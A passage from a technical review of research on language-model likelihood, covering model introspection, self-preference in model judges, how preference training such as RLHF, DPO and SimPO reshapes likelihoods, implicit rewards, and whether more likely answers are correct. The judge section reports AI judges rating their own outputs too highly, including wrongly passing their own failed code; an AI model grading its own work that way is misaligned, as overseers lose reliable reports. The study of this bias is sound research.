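However, the prompted method had the harder task in the experiment with single sentences. The model had to say Yes to each good sentence and No to each bad one, while the direct method only had to score the good sentence higher than its partner. When the prompt showed both sentences, accuracy rose for every model that had done better than chance. The models were also small or old by current standards, and saw no worked examples.

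Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used eight prompts and 1,048 minimal pairs, 378 from a linguistics journal. Every model scored above chance with both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with direct probabilities, and the larger ones did better when asked. So the advantage Hu and Levy found for direct measurement seems to have been partly due to the limits of small models.

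Even so, the two methods often disagreed about which sentence was better. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only about 0.25. For example, if each method picked the right sentence 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 68% of the pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on 76%.

Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers reveal anything about its own probabilities in particular. Any two competent models tend to prefer the same sentences, so a model's answers could correlate with its own probabilities without revealing anything specific to that model. They therefore compared each model's prompted preferences with its own probabilities and with those of the other models. Some of these models were nearly identical, such as copies of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers at the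 start of training. If a model had access to its own probabilities when answering, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

On the 294 pairs that divided the models enough to be informative, Song and colleagues found no correlation above 0.25 between prompted and direct preferences, even within one model. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of its twins or of other models in its family, and only slightly better than those of unrelated models. After adjusting for how similar two models' probabilities were, the researchers found no extra agreement within a model. The result was the same for the largest models and in a second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words. Some of the texts in that experiment were nonsense, so agreement on those texts could not come from knowing the right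 answer.

The low correlations were measured on the more contested pairs and would probably be higher on easy ones. The models tested also had no special training. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues reply that this comparison did not control for how similar the models were to begin with. Even after training, the models in *Looking Inward* failed to predict some properties of their behavior, most often when the response was long. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers. One proposed explanation is that a model predicts itself by briefly simulating its response, which would be feasible for a word but not for a paragraph. If that is right, asking a model about a long response is unlikely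 to recover its sequence log-likelihood.

The network predicts each next token as it reads a sentence in a prompt, so it computes information about the sentence's likelihood at some point. The experiments suggest that little of this information reaches its answer in a form specific to that model. A judgment about grammar can be accurate, and in large models more accurate than the likelihood, without reporting the likelihood.

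### Familiar text and model judges

The evidence looks different when models compare whole responses. Developers now often use a language model to judge which of two replies is better, and many of these judges show self-preference, meaning they rate their own replies too highly. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) measured this in eight models, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

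The judges were not told who had written which reply. Wataoka and colleagues suspected that the judges were responding to familiarity, since every model the researchers could check gave its own replies lower perplexity than those of other models. They sorted pairs of replies by the difference in the judge's perplexity and counted how often each reply won. For four of six open models, a reply's chance of winning depended clearly more on its perplexity than it did when people judged. Further tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models gave the same result. When the perplexity difference was about the same, it made little difference to most of the judges whether they had written the reply. Wataoka and colleagues infer that self-preference is mostly a preference for familiar text.

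Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, so the explanation remains untested for that model. Length may also account for part of the pattern, because judges are known to favor longer replies, which tend to have lower perplexity. They sorted the pairs by perplexity without controlling for length.

An experiment that changes the text itself gives stronger evidence that surface form affects verdicts. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference as the difference between how often a judge picked its own reply and how often a panel of other strong models picked it. This allows for the possibility that the judge's reply is better. They then had another model rewrite both replies in the same lively style while keeping the content. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama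 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Much of the bias therefore depended on wording. But they did not test whether perplexity was the reason, and a shared style could also make it harder for a judge to recognize its own writing.

Two studies from 2026 put limits on the perplexity explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether responses met specific criteria. For criteria that the responses had failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own responses by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures and 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of about 20.

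For nine open models, Pombal and colleagues could also compute perplexity. They sorted the responses each judge saw into quarters by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. If familiarity fully explained the ratio, it should fall to about 1. The table gives the results for the quarter with the lowest perplexity, the only one with enough of the judges' own responses for a reliable estimate.

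| Test | Self-preference ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

The effect that perplexity does not explain is sizable only on the programming test. It is tiny on medical advice and absent on explicit instructions. A quarter of all responses is also a broad group, so a judge's own responses may still be the more familiar ones within it. Self-recognition made a larger difference on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio was 1.88 for responses that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. These results count against the claim that familiarity explains all self-preference. They don't show whether judges favor familiar text in general, because the ratio only compares a judge's own responses with those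 of others.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the general preference more directly by having judges choose between answers in different languages. Using multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages, they paired a correct answer in one language with a wrong answer in another. The prompt told the judges to ignore the language, but most still favored English answers when the question was in English, perhaps because English text is more familiar to them.

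To test this, Zhou and colleagues compared the judge's preference for an answer with the difference in log perplexity between the two answers. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in the style of the judge's own reply, then measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so judges tended to prefer the less surprising answer, but perplexity accounted for only 9 to 16% of the variation in preference. At equal perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B, the judge they examined most closely, still leaned more towards an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English. Knowing the language helped predict this judge's preferences most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

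Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting leaves some noise in the perplexities, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is. Tokenization also differs between languages, so equal perplexity in two languages doesn't necessarily mean equal familiarity. Even if we allow generously for both problems, the figures suggest that familiarity is one of several influences on a judge.

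### When likelihood and verdict agree because of fluency

Likelihood and verdict can agree because of a modest shared influence, so their agreement doesn't show that they measure the same thing. Suppose a judge's verdict is the sum of how fluent a response is and how correct the judge thinks it is, while the likelihood is the sum of fluency and accidents of wording unrelated to correctness. If these three ingredients are independent and have equal variance, verdict and likelihood have a correlation of 0.5, although the likelihood contains no information about correctness.

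If the judge's view of correctness replaces fluency in the likelihood, and the verdict stays as it was, the correlation is again 0.5. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing equally fluent responses. Among those, the correlation is zero if the likelihood and verdict share only fluency, and about 0.71 if they share a view of what is correct.

Selecting equally fluent responses by the model's own perplexity would be a mistake, because perplexity given the question is the likelihood in another form. Holding it constant would remove most of the variation the test is meant to examine. Changing one fact in an otherwise identical text is better, although people may still make one claim more often than the other. Rewriting all the responses in one style, as Chen and colleagues did, works for longer answers. A second model could also measure fluency, but models trained on similar text tend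 to learn similar facts, so controlling for its scores would also remove some of the information about correctness.

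## What preference training does to likelihood

Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train the model to produce more of what people chose. The usual training also penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this training. People's preferences therefore determine how much each response's likelihood changes, but the likelihood itself still depends on wording, length and fluency as it did before, so a more likely response is not necessarily a better one.

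### The optimum

In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula connects rewards to choices:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

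Equal rewards mean an even split, and a difference of 0.5 means that 62% prefer the first response. Developers then train the language model to maximize the average, over its own responses, of

r(x, y) − β × log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

Here p_ref is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

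The best solution multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and divides by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this distribution p*. By definition, r = β log(p* / p_ref) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels p_ref and leaves β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which means p = p*. In logarithms:

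log p(y | x) = log p_ref(y | x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

The first term is the log-likelihood from before preference training, so a long response or one in rare words still starts at a disadvantage. The second is the learned preference, which counts for more when β is small. The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it does not affect their ranking. But it differs between prompts, so a response whose log-likelihood rose by 3 nats may have a lower reward than one whose log-likelihood rose by 1 nat on another prompt.

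Suppose two responses have log-likelihoods of −48 and −40 under the reference model, and the less likely one is better, with a reward 0.5 higher. If β is 0.1, training raises the better response's log-likelihood by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 nats relative to the other's. That still leaves it 3 nats behind, so even a perfectly trained model is about 20 times as likely to write the worse response. The ranking would flip only if the difference in reward exceeded 0.8, which corresponds to 69% of people preferring the better response.

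An observer could still find the better response by subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood from the trained model's. This resembles frequency correction, but the baseline is an earlier model given the same prompt rather than the same model without the prompt.

### DPO and the implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of likelihoods:

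r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Their method, DPO, therefore needs no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. If a response's gain is its log-likelihood minus its log-likelihood under the reference model, the loss for one pair is

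−log σ(β × gain of the preferred response − β × gain of the rejected response)

The implicit reward of a response is β times its gain. Before training, all gains are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Each update pushes the likelihood of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

In the example above, the better response has an implicit reward 0.5 higher than the other response's, but a log-likelihood 3 nats lower. Such conflicts are common in practice. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that the rejected response had the higher average log-likelihood per token in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly.

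### How often the preferred response is more likely

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a likelihood as the rejected one. The study tested open models trained with DPO or RLHF, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, on 1,000 examples from each of several common preference datasets. Most of the models had a ranking accuracy below 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

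The reference models also ranked responses poorly, although many had probably trained on the preferred ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on preferred responses and found little improvement. They did not find this surprising, because such training does not include the responses people rejected.

They then used the optimum formula to calculate how well a perfectly trained model would do. If a share α of raters prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry formula makes the difference in reward log[α / (1 − α)]. At the optimum, therefore,

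log p(preferred) − log p(rejected) = log p_ref(preferred) − log p_ref(rejected) + (1/β) × log[α / (1 − α)]

The idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the right side is positive. With 80% agreement and β at 0.1, the last term is 13.9 nats, which outweighs the 8-nat deficit in the example. The table shows results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset for which agreement rates were available. The idealized figures are medians over a range of β values.

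| Model | Raw likelihood | Idealized | Per-token average | Idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The models fell short of the idealized accuracy by 19 to 59 percentage points. Raw likelihood did worse than guessing, probably because people tend to prefer longer responses. Averaging over tokens brought accuracy to just above 50%.

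The idealized figures may be too high. Where all raters agreed, the formula gives an infinite difference, so Chen and colleagues replaced 100% with a number slightly below it. If only a few people rated a pair, a unanimous vote overstates how widely people share the preference. The models may also have trained on different data, in which case part of the gap comes from data they weren't trained on.

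A second experiment avoids that problem by measuring rankings on the training pairs. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on an Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless responses. For Pythia, they report that when the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

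A short theorem explains this. Let c be the number of nats by which the reference model favors the rejected response. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if the preferred response has gained at least c nats on the rejected one, which is equivalent to the DPO loss being at most −log σ(βc). In the earlier example, c is 8 and β is 0.1, so the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.37. A gain of 5 nats lowers it to 0.47, which is a substantial drop but leaves the ranking wrong. If c is 50, as it easily can be for long responses, the loss must fall to 0.007. The pairs that were hardest to correct were in fact much longer than the easy ones.

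A model with high ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily write well. Chen and colleagues compared Pythia's ranking accuracy during training with its win rate, which is how often GPT-4 rated the model's responses above a baseline's. Both rose at first. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They suggest that widening the margins too much damages writing abilities the model acquired in its original training.

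The theorem applies to any generation of models, so developers who train with DPO today face the same obstacle. The percentages are less certain to carry over. They come from models with about 7 billion parameters from 2024 or earlier, and stronger reference models or fresher training pairs could raise them. In 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues found that raw likelihood performed near chance on IFEval. This is some indirect evidence that the percentages do carry over, although it concerns correctness rather than people's preferences.

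### Reward against prior probability

The optimum formula has another consequence, for text that the trained model writes itself. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, rearrange it as

log p_ref(y) + r(y) / β = log p(y) + log Z

In a large random sample of the model's own texts, the average of log p(y) settles near a fixed value, as the average of many dice rolls does. The average of the reference model's log-likelihood plus the reward divided by β must then be nearly constant too. If β is 0.1 and one large sample has an average reward 0.1 higher than another, its average log-likelihood under the reference model must be about 1 nat lower.

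This holds only if the model is close to the optimum, the texts come from the model rather than from people, and the samples are large. It applies to averages, and the relation between individual texts can be the opposite. Tan and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 7B trained to be helpful, using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, with 2,000 texts for each. Average reward and average reference log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.93 across large samples redrawn from these texts, but the rank correlation across individual texts was +0.38.

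This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within a population disappears or reverses when comparing groups. In this experiment, the more likely of two texts under the reference model was usually the better one, but the sampling settings with the highest average likelihood produced the lowest average reward.

The −0.93 supports the theorem less directly than it seems to. The theorem assumes unmodified sampling, in which the average reward also settles near a fixed value, so there is little left to trade off in large samples. Most of the variation in the experiment came from changing the sampling settings, which changes the distribution that the theorem starts from. Tan and colleagues' 50,000 redrawn samples also came from only 25 sets of texts and a single model.

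### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' gains in log-likelihood over the reference model, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the preferred response's log-likelihood drops from −40 to −45 nats during training and the rejected one's from −42 to −60. The gap between them has widened by 13 nats, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred response.

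Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To study the simplest case, they trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, paired with two one-word answers.

When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 on average, a drop of 3.5 nats in log-likelihood. Much of the lost probability went to other ways of giving the same answer, such as "yes" and versions with a space in front. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

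The second result follows from how the model represents words. Its last layer has a vector for each token, and a token's raw score is the dot product of that vector and the network's internal state. A DPO update moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vectors are (5, 1) for "No", (6, 0) for "Never" and (−5, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents negativity. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the update direction is (5, 1) − (6, 0) = (−1, 1). The dot product of this direction with each vector gives the change in raw score, which is −4 for "No", −6 for "Never" and +6 for "Yes". The update makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

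For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the network's internal states. The score is H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|², where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of those states across the preferred and rejected responses. The higher the score, the more training tends to lower the preferred response's likelihood. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a term that directly rewards the preferred responses.

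Displacement also affects responses outside the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both preferred and rejected responses became much less likely on test data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, apart from small corrections, a DPO step raises a response's likelihood if the response wins its comparisons more often than the model's implicit reward predicts, and lowers it otherwise. For example, a response that people prefer 70% of the time can lose probability because the implicit reward already predicts 80%, so a falling likelihood doesn't necessarily mean that people, or the model, judge the response to be bad.

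Overconfident labels make the problem worse. *SLIME* (2026) describes a result by Azar and colleagues showing that when preferences always go the same way, DPO's implicit reward tends towards infinity and the penalty for leaving the reference model loses its effect. Many datasets record only one choice per pair, and training treats that choice the same as a unanimous preference.

### Training the average to rank responses

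SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, removes the reference model and uses the per-token average as the reward. If L is the sequence log-likelihood and m the number of tokens, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β × L_preferred / m_preferred − β × L_rejected / m_rejected − γ)

The target margin γ sets how far the preferred response's average log-probability per token should exceed the other response's. With typical settings of β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss falls below 0.69 only when the difference is more than 0.5 nats.

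*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) says that SimPO's reward ranks responses in the same order as their likelihood, which is often not true of DPO's. This holds for the average log-likelihood per token, but the total log-likelihood can rank two responses of different lengths the other way. The model samples from the distribution given by the total, and Chen and colleagues note that it is unclear how one would sample from the length-normalized version.

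In the main test of SimPO, GPT-4 Turbo compared the responses of a trained Mistral 7B with those of a baseline model. The win rates below are adjusted for response length.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% |
| SimPO without a target margin | 16.8% |
| SimPO with the sum instead of the average | 11.9% |

The summed log-probability did worst because long preferred responses start with low sums. To score them above the rejected responses, training had to inflate the probabilities of long sequences, and the model began to write long, repetitive text. That model's per-token average log-probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.82 with response length, compared with 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after SimPO.

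Raising γ kept increasing the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but beyond a certain point the win rate fell. The preferred responses also became less likely on average. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between ranking responses by preference and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated. So training can make likelihood a better guide to people's preferences, but setting γ too high makes the model's own responses worse.

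### Implicit rewards as judges of new responses

If the learned preference lies in the change from the reference model, that change should help judge responses the model never saw in training. Researchers test this by comparing the implicit reward with a separately trained reward model.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared a separately trained reward model with the implicit reward, which is calculated from how much preference training changes a response's likelihood. They trained both on the same data, starting from three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on new examples from the same dataset. On other datasets, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most, and the trained reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons.

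In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found larger differences in both directions. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general conversations, and measured how often each kind of reward ranked a pair correctly.

| Test | Trained reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
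| The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward was worse on new wordings of familiar material but better on unfamiliar subjects. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this advantage to future work. The implicit reward had no such advantage when they trained on math problems and tested on conversations and code, where the accuracy of both kinds of reward was close to chance.

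The implicit reward's weakness on new wordings was most obvious in a controlled experiment. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained models to prefer agreement. The trained reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

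They trace the difference to how each kind of reward is computed. A trained reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for responses that mean similar things. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability takes probability from others that fit the same place. Training a model to agree in one set of words can therefore make it less likely to agree in another. This is the same competition between surface forms, here affecting how training changes likelihoods. Subtracting the reference model's likelihood does not remove this competition, and leaving the reference model out did not close the gap between the two kinds of reward.

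Another proposed explanation was that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must also be able to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training, the implicit reward of Pythia 1B distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more often than the trained reward model, yet the model could not produce a single correct route. The implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ without the total probability of correct responses growing by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If that probability starts at one in a trillion, it is still negligible after growing by a factor of 150. The change in likelihood can therefore show an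 accurate judgment that does not appear in the raw likelihood or in what the model writes.

Results from *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark from May 2026, also favor trained reward models. Language models wrote four responses to each request in different styles, then wrote prompts that each called for one of them, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. On pairs of these responses, the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B was right 55.4% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the reward model from the same family and 70.0% for the best trained reward model. The two implicit rewards tested picked the best of four responses only 30 to 31% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. But all the responses were meant to be acceptable in content, so the benchmark tests whether a reward follows a requested style, not whether it recognizes errors.

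Asking a model for its verdict avoids much of the dependence on wording. In *RMGAP*, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct ranked 66.8% of pairs correctly when the score was the probability of a verdict token, but only 43.8% when it rated each response separately. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked eight small instruction-tuned models whether each response was suitable and ranked responses by the probability of "Yes". With prompts the researchers had selected to work well, the models agreed with the labels of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, in 60 to 78% of pairs on average. Razin and colleagues also trained models on the same preference data to give Yes or No verdicts. Their main conclusions about trained reward models, including the greater robustness to new wordings, also held for these verdicts.

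## When more likely responses are more often correct

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether more likely responses are more often correct. They found that likelihood often helps to predict which questions a model has answered correctly, but is a poor guide to which of several responses to the same question is correct. People often rely on likelihood to get better answers from a model, either by lowering the temperature, so that the model favors its most likely tokens, or by drawing many responses and keeping the most likely one.

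### Four comparisons

Zenn and Geiping tested 14 open models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families, half of them base models and half post-trained. They used six tests, which were MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exams), MMLU, HumanEval and IFEval. They generated responses with eight decoding methods, which are rules for turning a model's probabilities into text. Low temperature and three methods that cut off unlikely tokens work on one token at a time. Beam search and best-of-N search for the single most likely response. Best-of-N here draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest sequence log-likelihood. The other two methods approximate power sampling, which favors responses that are likely as a whole.

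They then made four comparisons:

- Across questions: are a model's more likely responses in a test more often correct?
- Within a question: among 32 responses to the same question, are the more likely ones more often correct?
- Across settings: when someone changes a setting of one method, such as the temperature, do likelihood and accuracy rise together?
- Across methods: do the methods that produce more likely responses also produce more correct ones?

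The answers can differ because questions differ in difficulty. In the invented example below, a model gives five responses to an easy question and five to a hard one. Each cell shows a response's log-likelihood and whether it is right.

| Question | Most likely | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −8, right | −9, right | −10, wrong | −11, right | −12, right |
| Hard | −38, wrong | −39, wrong | −40, right | −41, wrong | −42, wrong |

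Ranking all ten responses together gives an AUROC of 80%, because the easy question has both the higher likelihoods and most of the right responses. Within each question the AUROC is only 50%. Keeping the most likely response to each question gets one of the two questions right, the same as picking at random would on average.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, make the same point with the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If it gives 95% confidence to every answer to an easy question and 5% to every answer to a hard one, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

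Lowering the temperature can make the responses to both questions more likely, but it doesn't make the questions easier. Accuracy rises only if probability moves from wrong responses to right ones within each question. Decoding methods can also differ in how long or repetitive their responses are, so comparing methods may give a different result from any of the other comparisons.

### Strong across questions, weak within them

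To compare across questions, Zenn and Geiping sorted a test's responses by log-likelihood into ten equal groups and correlated each group's average log-likelihood with its share of correct responses. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation was close to 1 on MATH500, weaker but positive on four other tests, and negative on IFEval. Except for beam search, the decoding method made little difference. Post-trained models had mostly positive correlations, while base models' correlations varied more and were consistently negative on IFEval.

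A correlation between group averages can be close to 1 even when likelihood separates correct responses from incorrect ones poorly. If accuracy rose steadily from 60% in the least likely group to 78% in the most likely one, the correlation would be 1, but the AUROC would be about 58%. Zenn and Geiping also computed rank correlations from individual responses. These correlations showed the same pattern across tests and models but were less extreme.

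They suggest that base models may have seen few examples of people following instructions, or may fail to distinguish likely responses that follow an instruction from likely ones that ignore it. The email that lacked its ten placeholders was an example of this, although it came from a post-trained model.

The correlation across questions tended to be stronger where accuracy was higher. Over all combinations of test, decoding method and model, its strength correlated with accuracy at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. But the results cluster by test, and those from different decoding methods on the same model and test are hardly independent, so these figures may mostly reflect differences between the six tests.

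Among responses to the same question, the correlations between likelihood and correctness were spread about evenly on both sides of zero. Only MATH500 had a positive average. Correlations tended to be more positive for questions that the model answered correctly more often, though with a lot of overlap. A model's likelihoods may therefore be least useful for choosing a response to the questions it usually gets wrong, where a good choice would help most.

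Changing a method's settings almost always changed both likelihood and accuracy, but they moved in opposite directions about as often as in the same direction. To compare methods, Zenn and Geiping used a temperature of 0.25 as the baseline and gave every other method its best setting for each test. Many methods beat the baseline on at least one test, but none did so reliably across tests. Power sampling reliably found responses with higher likelihood, but they were not always more correct. Methods that cut off unlikely tokens often gave responses that were less likely but more correct.

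In an abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, Zenn and Geiping write that power sampling often makes responses both more likely and more correct than low temperature does, whereas beam search and best-of-N often make them more likely but less correct. The full paper supports this for MATH500 but not as a general rule. The paper's beam search also divided scores by length, so it often produced long responses with lower likelihoods than the baseline's.

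### Does length explain the correlation?

Length alone could produce a correlation across questions, since hard questions tend to need longer answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well length alone predicts correctness in eight open models. Its AUROC was 84 to 93% on MATH-500, 76 to 97% across all the mathematics tests, and 52 to 80% on multiple-choice questions. Zenn and Geiping's correlations were strongest on MATH-500, so some of that strength probably comes from length.

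Zenn and Geiping repeated three of their four comparisons with the per-token average. The rank correlations across questions hardly changed, which suggests that length does not fully explain them. Within methods, the results changed mainly for beam search. Across methods, many individual results changed sign, but there was still no consistent relation. Except for beam search, the methods produced responses of similar length. These checks are useful but incomplete, because dividing by length can overcorrect, and the paper does not compare responses of equal length or repeat the comparison within a question.

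The paper provides even less evidence about models that reason at length before answering. Zenn and Geiping turned on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models but kept the limit of 3,072 tokens, and the models often reached it before giving an answer. Accuracy fell on three of the six tests. These runs don't show whether more likely responses would have been correct more often if the models had been able to finish.

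Althoubi compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, allowing 32,768 tokens. He fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including the average log-probability of the final answer's tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that signal had a weight of +0.13 with reasoning off and −0.18 with it on. In the second case, a more probable final answer counted as evidence that the answer was wrong. Althoubi's explanation is that the model has already settled on an answer while reasoning, so the last tokens show only how firmly it settled. However, each weight depends on the other five signals, and the 32-billion-parameter model's weight was negative in both modes. The result also covers only the final answer's tokens, not the whole response.

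### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling as a way to draw better responses from a base model without training it. The method draws each response y to a prompt x with probability

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z_α(x)

where Z_α(x) makes the probabilities of all responses add up to one. With α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

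Low temperature raises probabilities to the same power, but it does this separately for each token and rescales each time. The two methods can favor different responses, as in this example adapted from Karan and Du. A model can begin a solution with "Factor", which leads to one possible response, or with "Substitute", which leads to two equally likely ones. In the table, α is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

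| Response | Original probability | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor … | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Substitute …, version 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Substitute …, version 2 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Low temperature squares the probabilities of the opening words, 0.44 for "Factor" and 0.56 for "Substitute", and so favors "Substitute". This makes the most likely complete response less likely than before. Power sampling instead squares the probabilities of the complete responses, which favors "Factor".

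Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a plausible step can lead to many poor continuations. But if the two "Substitute" responses are different wordings of the same correct solution and "Factor" leads to a mistake, power sampling reduces the chance of a correct response from 56% to 45%. Competition between wordings affects power sampling too, because the method favors answers whose probability is concentrated in a few exact strings.

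Zenn and Geiping derive a formula that shows when power sampling helps. For any single question,

change in accuracy per unit of α = covariance of correctness and log-likelihood

with the covariance taken over the responses that power sampling gives at that α. It is positive when the correct responses have higher log-likelihoods than the wrong ones on average. In the example of the easy and hard questions, it is zero for both. A strong correlation across questions therefore doesn't help power sampling, which depends on the relation within each question. This fits the finding that it did best on MATH500, the one test where that relation was positive on average.

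### What the gains in reasoning show

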